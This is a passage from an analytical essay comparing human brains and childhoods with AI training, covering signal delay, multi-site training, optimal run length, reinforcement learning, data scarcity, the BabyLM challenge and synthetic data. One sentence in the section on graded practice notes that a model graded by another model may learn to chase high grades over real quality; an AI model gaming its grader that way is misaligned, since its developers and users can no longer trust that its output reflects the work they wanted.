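The dwarf planet could train a network of only 330 billion parameters, using 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about one-seventy-fifth of what GPT-6 Astra took. A smaller machine can train a larger network when all its parts have to work together this closely. Once trained, the dwarf planet's network would take 16 minutes to write a 300-word answer, because each token needs 240 exchanges in the forward pass, which take 2.4 seconds.

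A machine 950 meters across would still have billions of times the volume of Bostrom's largest brain, so his conclusion that machines have much more room still holds. But he overstated how much more room they have by a factor of about a billion.

Distance also isn't the main cause of delay in today's machines. Eight GPUs in the same box take about 10 microseconds to combine their results, although a signal could cross the box in about a hundredth of a microsecond. Starting programs and passing messages along take up the rest. Engineers can reduce that kind of delay, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think that anything like present technology would allow at most about a tenfold cut. In a large brain, a much larger share of the delay comes from signals traveling along nerve fibers, which an animal can't replace with optical fibers.

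### One training run at several sites

A developer can still use computers a thousand kilometers apart if they seldom need to exchange data. Data parallelism makes this possible because each site processes its own share of the batch and exchanges corrections once per step. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes training of this kind on groups of 8,960 TPU chips, with the groups spread over multiple data centers.

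If the 1-trillion-parameter network, which takes 1.6 seconds per step, were divided between two sites 1,000 kilometers apart, one round trip would take about 10 milliseconds, less than 1 percent of the step. If the sites divided every layer instead, the 480 exchanges would take almost 5 seconds, and the run would last about nine months rather than three.

Bandwidth is the harder problem. At two bytes per correction, each site has to send 2 terabytes to the other in every step, which requires a link of about 10 terabits per second. Much larger runs would need far more. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* considers links of 4,000 to 20,000 terabits per second between data centers.

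Developers accept the trouble of training across distant sites mainly to get more electricity. Epoch AI expects that by 2030 a single campus could have 1 to 5 gigawatts, enough for a run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A network of sites in different regions could draw on 2 to 45 gigawatts and support a run of up to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch also suggests that developers may spread training over more clusters if they can no longer make runs longer.

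Extra sites don't move the latency wall, however, because they all share one batch. Once that batch exceeds the critical size, another site adds little except cost. If Ringo and colleagues are right, the brain's two hemispheres evolved to do different work in response to a similar problem. But two data centers that divide a batch do the same work on different text, and they have to synchronize every parameter before either can continue.

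## Training time: a human childhood and a months-long training run

The estimate of the latency wall assumes a three-month training run. A three-year run would have time for twelve times as many steps and do twelve times as much computation on the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that it isn't worth training a model for more than about nine months, though three years doesn't sound excessive compared with the roughly 18 years people take to grow up.

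### Why a later start can win

Chips and training methods keep improving, but a training run is mostly limited to those available when it began. Suppose two companies with the same budget both want a model ready by January 2030. One starts in January 2027 and trains for three years. The other waits until spring 2029 and trains for less than nine months, with newer chips and better methods. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) worked out which starting date gets the most from the budget.

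Let L be the length of the run and g the yearly rate at which hardware and methods improve together. For a run that has to end by a fixed date,

$$\text{effective computation} \propto L \times e^{-gL}$$

The first factor is the time the chips have to work. The second is the penalty for starting early with worse equipment. If a company delays the start by one day, it loses a fraction 1/L of its training time (with L in days), but everything it does in the remaining time is better by a fraction g (per day). Waiting pays as long as g is larger than 1/L, so the best length is

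$$L = \frac{1}{g}$$

Epoch AI's figures are that algorithms improve 3-fold a year, meaning that the same result takes a third as much computation, and that computing per dollar improves 1.35-fold. Converted to continuous rates, these give

$$g = \ln 3 + \ln 1.35 \approx 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40 \text{ per year}$$

$$L = \frac{1}{1.40} \approx 0.715 \text{ years} \approx 8.6 \text{ months}$$

Epoch's 90 percent interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

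The same formula also gives the cost of choosing a different length:

| Length of run | Effective computation, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 24 months | 46% |
| 36 months | 17% |

The company that started in 2027 would end up with about a sixth of its rival's effective computation. But a company that trained for a full year would lose only 6 percent, so training a few months past the nine-month mark makes little difference.

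Sevilla and colleagues argue that training runs have a best length, even though a company could train for three years and release its model whenever it was ready. Many companies start runs at different times, so the most compute-intensive model in any given quarter will come from the company whose run was closest to that length. They also expect real runs to be shorter than the formula suggests, because chips break, errors force developers to throw away unfinished work, and nobody wants to commit money for years when the future is uncertain. A developer that rents chips has even more reason to wait, because it can rent a huge number of them for a short time just before release.

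### Faster progress makes the best run shorter

How fast methods improve matters most, and nobody knows that rate well. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The table holds hardware improvement at 1.35-fold a year. Its last row uses a scenario from the research organization Forethought in which AI systems do all the research and double algorithmic efficiency every month.

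| Yearly improvement in methods | Best length of run |
|---|---|
| None | 40 months |
| 2-fold | 12 months |
| 3-fold | 8.6 months |
| 10-fold | 4.6 months |
| 50-fold | 2.8 months |
| Doubling every month | 1.4 months |

The 10-fold guess probably overstates the benefit of waiting, because it includes gains from better training data and from the later stages of training. Developers can add some of those gains to a run already under way.

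*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the measure of error OpenAI publishes for its base models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Part of this speed-up may be a one-time catch-up. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong contributor gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up base-model training for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the formula shouldn't treat the recent pace as permanent.

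Growing budgets are another reason to wait, because a company that starts later can spend more on chips. In the 2022 analysis, the best run length was 3.6 years when only hardware was improving, and adding spending growth of about 2.8-fold a year cut it to 9.1 months. Epoch AI has since conceded that this effect may be limited, because a developer can add newly bought chips during a run.

Adding chips doesn't remove the effect completely, because the training method is more or less fixed at the start, and chips that arrive in the sixth month still run the same method. Sevilla and colleagues added this case to their analysis in May 2026 and got 10.2 months, compared with 1.2 years if budgets don't grow. The same equation gives about 6.6 months with Epoch's newer rates for algorithms and hardware and the old figure for spending.

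### Runs have stopped getting longer

Epoch AI looked at 38 large language models released after 2020, each among the five largest by training computation when it came out. Their training times grew by about 40 percent a year. If that growth continued, training times would reach the best length in May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The individual runs suggest that the growth has already stalled. These figures come from a longer Epoch AI list, which ends in July 2025.

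| Model | Published | Training time | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 days | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 64 days | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 180 days | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 days | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 89 days | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 days | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |

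Grok 3 used 17 times as much computation as GPT-4 but took no longer to train. If training time had grown 1.4-fold a year from GPT-4's, it would have reached about 180 days by the time of Grok 3. Falcon-180B did take 180 days, but it used much less computation than GPT-4 and ran on only 4,096 GPUs, so its training time reflects a shortage of chips more than how long frontier models take to train.

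The leading companies rarely say how long their 2026 runs took. According to gw, outside estimates for the largest runs are usually three to four months. That would fit the five or six months between OpenAI's model code-named Spud, from about March, and the training behind GPT-6.2. According to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026), Elon Musk said in May that an xAI base model with 1.5 trillion parameters had finished training, and in July that one with 2 trillion would finish its initial training the following week. The two finish dates are two to three months apart, though the runs may have overlapped.

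If the largest training runs now take three and a half months and their length starts growing 1.4-fold a year again, they will reach 8.6 months in mid-2029. If methods improve 10-fold a year, the best length is 4.6 months, which the runs would reach in the autumn of 2027.

Epoch AI warned that the computation used to train the largest models could grow more slowly once training runs stopped getting longer, because longer runs had contributed about a third of the growth since 2018. Training computation has kept growing about fivefold a year, so developers seem to have avoided this slowdown by using more chips.

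### Developers don't choose run lengths this way

In 2023, a researcher in a mentorship program run by Epoch and Harvard students tested the model on past training runs. The resulting post, *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, started with 746 runs, but most had no recorded length, and only 95 were usable. The longest took six months, which exceeded only the strictest of the model's four upper bounds. That bound, 5.4 months, assumed that hardware, algorithms and budgets were all improving.

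The developers' behavior fits the model much less well. If they were waiting for better hardware, they should have been using new chips, but the average run used a GPU that was 2.54 years old and delivered about half as much computing per dollar as the best available. Among runs that started in the same year, longer ones didn't use worse chips, so there was no sign of a trade-off between length and hardware quality. The largest and longest runs showed the same patterns.

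One reason is that a new generation of chips arrives only every one or two years, so a developer who postpones a three-month run by a few weeks usually gets the same chips. A developer can also reuse its chips after the run, so buying them shortly before the deadline is less wasteful than it is in the model. Members of EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, told the researcher that progress was too hard to predict for anyone to plan around it this way.

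The post concludes with more than 95 percent confidence that the model doesn't describe how developers chose run lengths. The upper bound could still hold, because developers who also want a model soon should choose a shorter run than the formula gives. But many other theories would also predict runs of less than nine months, so the short length of most runs only weakly supports this one.

Epoch's later list has two runs that exceeded 8.6 months, both for systems that learned to play games. DreamerV3 is listed at 272 days, but it used so little computation that a single accelerator could have done the whole run in that time. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, took 296 days. OpenAI kept improving the program during those ten months and carried the learned parameters over to each new version. OpenAI later trained a new network from scratch with the final methods in only about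 two months. A company that had waited for those methods could have started eight months later and finished at the same time.

### Practice on tasks that take hours

Predicting text is the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the second stage, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems, writing code and being helpful assistants. The model attempts a task, and a program or another model scores the attempt. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

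This stage has become very important. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from OpenAI's data that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after the first stage.

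Reinforcement learning is slow for a different reason than text prediction. In text prediction, the correct answer is already in the text, so the program can check millions of tokens at once. But in reinforcement learning, the model has to write out each attempt token by token, run any programs it has written and wait for the results. In a small experiment on safety training, *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning was the most expensive stage because every step generates several attempts at each task.

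A developer can run thousands of attempts side by side, but the next update can't use them until they have finished. The updates also have to follow one another, as they do in text prediction. If a model needs 1,000 updates and each waits for one round of attempts, the minimum time depends on how long an attempt takes:

| Time per attempt | Time for 1,000 updates |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 days |
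| 44 minutes | 31 days |
| 8 hours | 11 months |
| 3 days | 8 years |

The second row uses Claude Fable 5.2's average time per task at maximum effort in Artificial Analysis' tests. The last row would be infeasible, because only 87 updates of three days each fit in a run of 8.6 months. More chips don't help much. They allow more attempts per update, which makes each update more reliable, but with the same diminishing returns as when a batch grows beyond the critical size.

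Developers can avoid some of this delay. They can pay more to generate tokens faster, or score the steps of a long task separately so that the model learns something before it reaches the end. They can also start new attempts before the slowest old ones have finished, though the model then learns from attempts by a slightly outdated version of itself. If training still works with attempts that are ten updates old, the 11 months in the table shrink to about one. None of these methods speeds up events outside the computer. If the task is to grow a cell culture or find out whether customers return next month, each attempt still has to wait for the result.

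Waiting also wastes chip capacity. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in the first stage but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning. Their appendix uses even lower figures.

Some people expect real-world practice to hold AI back for much longer than a training run takes, because they think a model would need millions of recorded attempts at every job, which would take years or decades to collect. Forethought's article on data bottlenecks argues that this need probably wouldn't stop AI progress from accelerating. Collecting attempts is at least easier to speed up than making successive updates to a model, because a million offices can each record a day's work on the same day.

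### Every child starts again

Parents need a lot of food to raise a child. A child who eats an average of 1,800 kilocalories a day until the age of 18 consumes about 12 million kilocalories, or 14 megawatt-hours. A mother who is feeding one child may also have to wait longer before she can have another. Species with larger brains tend to mature later, so a species that evolves a larger brain usually needs more food to raise each offspring and has longer gaps between births.

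The training formula can describe part of this trade-off. Suppose that every year of growing up adds equally to what an adult can do, and that a child has a constant 5 percent risk of dying each year. The expected benefit of a childhood lasting L years is then L × e^(−0.05L), which peaks at 1/0.05 = 20 years. With a risk of 10 percent, it peaks at 10 years. The numbers are invented and real growth isn't so even, but it makes sense that animals in dangerous places should mature sooner. The risk of a longer training run is instead that the model may be out of date when it is finished.

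The other similarity is that some learning has to happen in order. A child can't learn algebra before numbers, and a network can't make its thousandth update before its first. But a developer can shorten each update by buying more chips, at least until signal delay becomes the limit, while parents have no similar way to shorten a childhood. Lee estimates that Microsoft's data center in Atlanta could do 23 training runs as large as GPT-4's each month. If one run could use the whole site efficiently, the work that took OpenAI about three months in 2022 would take little more than a day.

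Adults can't be copied, so every surgeon has to spend some 30 years growing up and training, and so does each replacement when they retire. Once a model is trained, a company that wants more copies only has to copy a file and find chips to run it on. Training GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, which would use about 120,000 megawatt-hours at the efficiency of Colossus 2's chips at full speed. That is as much energy as the food for almost 9,000 childhoods, and the true figure is probably several times higher because real runs are less efficient. But OpenAI only has to train the model once, however many people use it.

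Copying a model also has limits. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling labor, land and machinery can at least double the output of goods, but two research teams may make the same discovery. Identical copies of a model are likely to have this problem because they have the same knowledge and blind spots, whereas a hundred surgeons each had a different childhood.

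Later models can also build on earlier ones. xAI made Grok 4.5 from a 1.5-trillion-parameter base it had already trained. According to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*, reinforcement learning was still improving the model while employees tested it. Developers can also train a new model on an old one's output, which they call distillation. Epoch AI's article on software progress gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the older model's capabilities and took only 3 percent as much computation to train.

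Companies can also reuse what they learn by trial and error, which may be worth more than the parameters. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with about 10 percent going to the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest paid for experiments, and a competitor that learns what worked can skip some of them. The Chinese company MiniMax, which Anthropic accused of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude, put about 23 percent of its spending into final runs. But another Chinese company, Z.ai, put in about 12 percent, so it isn't clear that followers generally save this way.

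A larger network or a new design usually still has to be trained from scratch, as xAI's 2-trillion-parameter model was. This gives machines something like a generation time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how much retraining would matter if AI systems were improving their own software at an accelerating pace. In one set of simulations, software improves without limit after 5 months if every new idea takes effect immediately. With continual retraining, reaching that point takes 16 months if the first training run lasts 100 days, and 10 months if it lasts 30 days.

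Real software would reach some limit before then, and the calculation leaves out improvements that don't require retraining. It also assumes that developers use efficiency gains to shorten later runs. When training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can either train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time, provided that enough chips can work on it at once. In human evolution, each generation has taken 20 years or more, and a better-designed brain doesn't halve the time the next child takes to grow up.

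## Training data: a child's experience and a model's text

Jacob Cannell, who argued that a much smaller brain would overheat, also thinks that the human brain is already too big for what a person can learn in a lifetime. He bases this on the compute-optimal rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. If each synapse counts as a parameter, the lower estimate of 10¹⁴ synapses calls for

$$10^{14} \times 20 = 2 \times 10^{15}\ \text{tokens}$$

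A child hears on the order of 10⁸ words, or about 1.3 × 10⁸ tokens, which is one 15-millionth of the number required. By the same rule, 10⁸ words are enough for a network of only 6.7 million parameters. A brain with 6.7 million synapses, at the human ratio of synapses to neurons, would have fewer than 6,000 neurons.

Estimates of how many words a child encounters vary, but not by enough to matter here. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, gives an approximate upper bound of 30 to 40 million words by age three. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) gives ranges for age five that run from 6 million to 60 million. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an average of about 350 million words by college age, which would still be 4 million times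 too few.

If Cannell is right, a network can be too large for its experience, and more chips or electricity won't help.

### Is the brain too big for a lifetime?

Words are only a small part of what a child takes in. In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) assume that a child is awake for 4,000 hours a year, or about 2.6 × 10⁸ seconds by age 18. To reach 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, each second would have to count as 7.7 million tokens. Nobody knows the right conversion, but at 1,000 tokens per second the total would still be almost 8,000 times too small.

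Today's networks also have trouble learning from this kind of input. Frank and colleagues trained a network to match words with objects, using 2,441 hours of video from cameras that 48 children wore on their heads, along with the speech around them. They then tested whether it could pick the right picture out of four. With a vision system already trained on 1.7 billion internet images, the network got 81.6 percent right. With a vision system trained only on the children's videos, it did far worse, though better than guessing.

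Most of the footage taught the network little about words. An AI model judged that only about 10 percent of the utterances referred to something in view. Training on just those gave a score of 88.8 percent, higher than training on all the data. The whole collection covers only about seven months of waking life, so the experiment doesn't measure how much can be learned from 18 years of seeing.

Genes also give a child a head start that a network with random weights doesn't have. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) includes the argument that the genome is a compressed record of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. But the genome is too small to store the strengths of individual synapses. It has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes, while 10¹⁴ synapses would take up 62.5 terabytes. Genes can supply a general layout and rules for learning, much as a program defines a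 network before training.

The more serious problem is that the compute-optimal rule describes how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between network size and text. A developer who halves the size of the network can train it on twice as much text with the same compute. An animal can't make that trade, because a child with half the synapses would not get any more experience to learn from.

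The table applies the scaling law behind the rule to a fixed 10⁸ words of text, using the constants from *Chinchilla Scaling*.

| Parameters | Error due to limited size | Error due to limited text |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 million (20 tokens each) | 2.03 | 2.22 |
| 670 million | 0.41 | 2.22 |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.006 | 2.22 |

By this formula, the enormous network is the best of the three. It wastes computation, because nearly all the improvement comes well before 10¹⁴ parameters, but its size does no harm. (The formula leaves out overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting anything new. No one has tested it anywhere near the last row.)

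A brain could still be too large for its experience in another sense, if the last synapses it added didn't help the animal enough to justify the food they used. Cannell mentions that whales and elephants, which have little to stop them from growing bigger brains, ended up with roughly the same order of neurons and synapses as humans. A shortage of experience might explain that, but so might food or signal delay. The best brain size for an animal depends on how hard food is to get and how much the animal benefits from learning, and the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter doesn't measure either. It is also unclear whether a synapse needs as much data as a parameter.

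So the calculation shows that people learn language from very little text, not that our brains are too big. Researchers have been trying to get networks to do the same.

### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is an annual competition, begun in 2023, to train the best language model on about as much text as a child hears. One track allows 100 million words and another 10 million. The larger limit is a little above the 24 to 84 million words that *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates a child hears by age 12. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times the larger limit.

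Contestants may choose their own text, but the organizers supply a collection. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the 100-million-word version has 28 million words from conversations with children, 26 million from children's stories and 22 million from film subtitles. Most of the rest is simplified Wikipedia articles and recorded dialogue.

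Since 2025 the rules have also limited repetition to the equivalent of ten passes through the full word budget. The organizers had noticed that entries did better with more passes, which favored teams with more computers. They also thought it implausible that a child hears everything hundreds of times.

One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant*, syntax learning, compared the best models from several years:

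| | Words of training text | BLiMP score, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | none | 50 |
| GPT-2, a standard design | 100 million | 75 |
| GPT-BERT, winner in 2024 | 10 million | 81 |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86 |
| One person | | about 90 |
| Several people's answers combined | | 96 |

Training GPT-BERT on ten times as much text removed only about a quarter of its errors. Its better design helped more than the extra text did, since GPT-BERT beat GPT-2 after training on a tenth as much text.

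The gap between models and people looks small here but is much wider on harder grammar. English speakers turn "the boy who is tall can swim" into a question by moving "can" to the front, even though "is" comes first in the sentence. Models trained on under 100 million words did barely better than chance at forming questions, and more text didn't help. Bazin and colleagues cite studies in which children reach adult-like grammar by age five, after about 50 million words.

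They also found that using text similar to what children hear made little consistent difference. In one comparison, GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. This suggests children's advantage comes from how they learn, or from something that a transcript leaves out.

Training on images as well as text hasn't helped so far, though images might be what text-only training lacks. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry trained on both beat the organizers' baselines. The organizers have since merged the image-and-text track into the others.

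### The 2026 entries

The latest scores on the 10-million-word track average nine measures, including grammar, world knowledge, keeping track of moved objects and how well a model's predictions match human reading times. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top entry on 8 September 2026 had 42.25 points. That entry came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system at Zhejiang University that plans and runs research by itself. The best entry from another team had 41.80, and the GPT-2 baseline had 37.38 in July.

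These averages aren't percentages of human ability, and the leading entries have very similar average scores. On BLiMP, the entries that Yang and colleagues list score between 67 and 73 percent, below the 81 percent that GPT-BERT scored in 2024, when the rules set no limit on repetition.

Redesigning a network can still help it learn from limited data. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) designed part of the network to represent relations between words separately from the words themselves. Their best model ranked sixth of 55 on the 100-million-word track at the time of writing. In their tests on 10 million words, the new design scored higher than matched standard designs on BLiMP, by the widest margin on sentence structure.

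BabyLM also gives some evidence about Cannell's claim, because nearly all the entries are far too large by the compute-optimal rule. Under that rule, a model trained on 10 million words should have about 670,000 parameters, but the GPT-2 baseline has 124 million. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a model that reuses the same layers several times and so needs only 12 million parameters. It scored higher than the GPT-2 baseline on BLiMP (71.2 to 65.2) but had a lower overall average (35.4 to 37.4). The designs differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Still, a network with almost 200 times the recommended number of parameters evidently can learn from 10 million words.

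### Why children need fewer words

A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times at the zoo. Frank measured this change in 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old, using their parents' reports of which words they said. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age as

$$\text{odds} \propto t^{\kappa}$$

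where t is the child's age, which stands in for the amount of language heard so far. If κ were 1, twice as much language would double the odds. In the five groups of children, it averaged between 10.6 and 13.3. At 10.6, the odds rise about 1,500-fold between a child's first and second birthdays.

Frank also trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children. The models' κ stayed at around 1, which means they kept learning at a steady rate, while the children got better at learning.

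Some of the children's acceleration may come from learning to pronounce words, because the reports cover only what they say. Frank also suggests that their memory and processing speed improve, and that they use the words they know to work out new ones. A large language model does something similar when it picks up a new word from its prompt. But according to research cited in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the circuits for this develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Even the larger BabyLM track allows only about 1.3 billion, counting repeated text. These small models may therefore stop training before they are able to learn quickly.

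### When public text runs out

Most developers have avoided this problem by collecting more text. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that developers would use up all the high-quality text before 2026. The most recent revision, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), puts the date between 2026 and 2032. It estimates the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and the benefit of reusing some text. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

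Applying the compute-optimal rule to each of these figures gives a network size. The last column is calculated from the 10²⁷ FLOP used for GPT-6 Astra in 2026, assuming that the compute used in the largest runs keeps growing fivefold a year.

| Usable text, in tokens | Parameters at 20 tokens each | Training FLOP | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 5 trillion | 3 × 10²⁷ | mid-2027 |
| 300 trillion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | autumn 2028 |
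| 1,000 trillion | 50 trillion | 3 × 10²⁹ | spring 2030 |

A network with 10¹⁴ parameters, one for each synapse on the lower estimate, would need nearly seven times the middle figure.

Developers who train smaller networks for longer, to make them cheaper to run, will use up the text sooner. At Llama 3's ratio of about 200 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a network of only 1.4 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2.5 times the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra, which the largest runs could reach in 2027.

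New writing will add little to the supply of training text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that text on the web grows by only 3 percent a year, while the computation used to train models on it grows fourfold each year.

There is no sign of a slowdown yet. OpenAI's base models have improved faster in 2026 than before, even though the first forecast expected good text to have run out by then. The company may still have plenty of text, or it may have learned to use the text better.

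### Learning more from the same text

A developer who runs short of text can train on the same text again. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a scaling law for repeated data, in which each extra pass through the data helps, but less than the one before. Kim and colleagues found that this law does not always hold. They gave their models only 200 million tokens and as much computation as they could use. After too many passes, the models overfitted and predicted new text less accurately. Enlarging the network eventually had the same effect, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

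The team removed this limit, which looks like the one Cannell had in mind, by increasing a setting called weight decay. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorize chance details of the text. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that and other settings adjusted, larger networks did better up to 140 times the size that the compute-optimal rule recommends.

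The gains from size were still limited. By the team's formula, going from 300 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowers the error from about 3.60 to 3.47, and even an infinitely large network would lower it only to 3.43.

Training several networks separately and averaging their predictions worked better. Each network starts from different random weights and is trained on the text in a different order, so it may pick up patterns that the others miss. Together, three 300-million-parameter networks did better than the estimate for a single network of infinite size. The table gives the lowest error the team expects from each method on the same 200 million tokens.

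| Method | Lowest expected error | Equivalent increase in text |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, best size | 3.75 | none |
| One network, strong weight decay, any size | 3.43 | 2.29-fold |
| Any number of 300-million-parameter networks | 3.27 | not given |
| Any number of networks of any size | 3.17 | 5.17-fold |

The last three rows are extrapolations. The best combination the team trained, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to training on 3.75 times as much text.

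A group of networks takes more computation to run than a single one, but the developer doesn't have to keep them all. Kim and colleagues had eight networks generate text, then trained a single network of 300 million parameters on a mixture of that text and the original. The single network kept 83 percent of the group's improvement.

It's less certain that the gains would hold at full scale. The team found similar gains at every size it tested, up to 1.6 billion tokens, but the full stock of public text is almost 200,000 times as large. If the fivefold gain did hold, it would cover about two years of growth, because under the compute-optimal rule, a fivefold yearly increase in computation requires about 2.2 times as much text each year.

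In an experiment closer to practical use, the team trained eight copies of an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model separately on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. The copies' combined predictions averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for a single copy trained the usual way on 73 billion tokens.

In the 2026 work on BabyLM, Qiushi Engine found that repeating a passage exactly and restating it in other words taught a model different ways of using context, and that the better method depended on the task. It used short restatements to build its first leading model.

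### Making new experience

Rewritten passages are one kind of synthetic data, which is training material that a model produces. A model can also write textbook explanations, invent exercises or translate documents. Synthetic data can present facts in a form that is easier to learn from, but it doesn't add facts that the model didn't already have. Several studies have found that models get worse when they train on their own output, a problem called model collapse. Kim and colleagues avoided it by mixing the generated text with real text. A network trained on this mix did better than the equally large network that had written the generated text.

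Reinforcement learning can go further because it brings in information from outside the model. When a model runs a program it has written, plays a game to the end, or submits a proof to a program that checks each step, the result doesn't depend on what the model predicted.

In 2023 it wasn't clear that this would work at scale. Patel wrote his essay as a debate between a skeptic and a believer. The skeptic claims that models need about 100,000 times as much text as seems to exist, and that no one has shown that reinforcement learning can add to a model's underlying abilities. The believer answers that practice becomes useful once a model gets hard problems right even one time in a hundred, because training can then build on those successes. Patel leaned toward the believer, but thought the models looked doomed without such methods. The believer turned out to be mostly right, since most of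 OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training done after the text-prediction stage.

This kind of experience costs computation. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If a developer keeps only the successful attempts, the cost of each useful token depends on how often the model succeeds:

| Successful attempts | FLOP per parameter to write one useful token |
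|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 |

In the middle row, producing a token costs about 33 times as much as training on it. With real methods, the model also learns something from failures, so this figure probably overstates the cost. But the model learns almost nothing from a problem it never solves, however many attempts the developer pays for. Developers therefore need difficult problems that the model can sometimes solve, and they have to replace them as the model improves.

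Practice works best where a program can check the answers with little computation, as in mathematics and programming. No such program exists for a historical essay or advice to a friend. Another model can grade those, but the model being trained may then learn to produce whatever gets high grades instead of writing well.

Entrants in the 2025 BabyLM competition tried teaching of this kind. In the winning entry of the interaction track, a larger model graded the student model's stories for coherence, readability and creativity. Charpentier and colleagues found that entries trained with a teacher generally did worse than those trained only on text. This is weak evidence against graded practice in general, because models this small may write too few good stories to learn from.

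### How large is too large?

Suppose a developer trains a network on all 300 trillion tokens of public text. By the scaling law with the same constants, the shortage of text adds about 0.0105 to the error. If the network has about 25 trillion parameters, its limited size adds the same amount, for a total of 0.021. Ten times as many parameters would reduce the total to 0.015, but even an infinitely large network couldn't get it below 0.0105.

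With a fixed amount of text and a fixed training method, there is a size beyond which making a network larger is hardly worth the extra computation. But a network doesn't seem to become too large to learn at any size, as long as the developer adjusts the training to suit it. The most useful size can also change, because better methods get more out of the same text and practice adds experience that the text didn't contain.

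The supply of public text is nearly fixed for the next few years, since no company can buy a second supply of that size. Developers can pay for more practice on problems with checkable answers, and one with enough chips can run thousands of attempts at once. A child can't gain experience in parallel this way, so a larger brain still gets only the same 4,000 waking hours a year.

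## Using only part of the network at a time: sparse firing and mixture-of-experts models

Kimi K3, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, the model uses 104 billion of them, or 3.7 percent, to process each token. Most of the human cortex is also quiet at any moment. By one estimate, fewer than 1 percent of its neurons can fire strongly at once.

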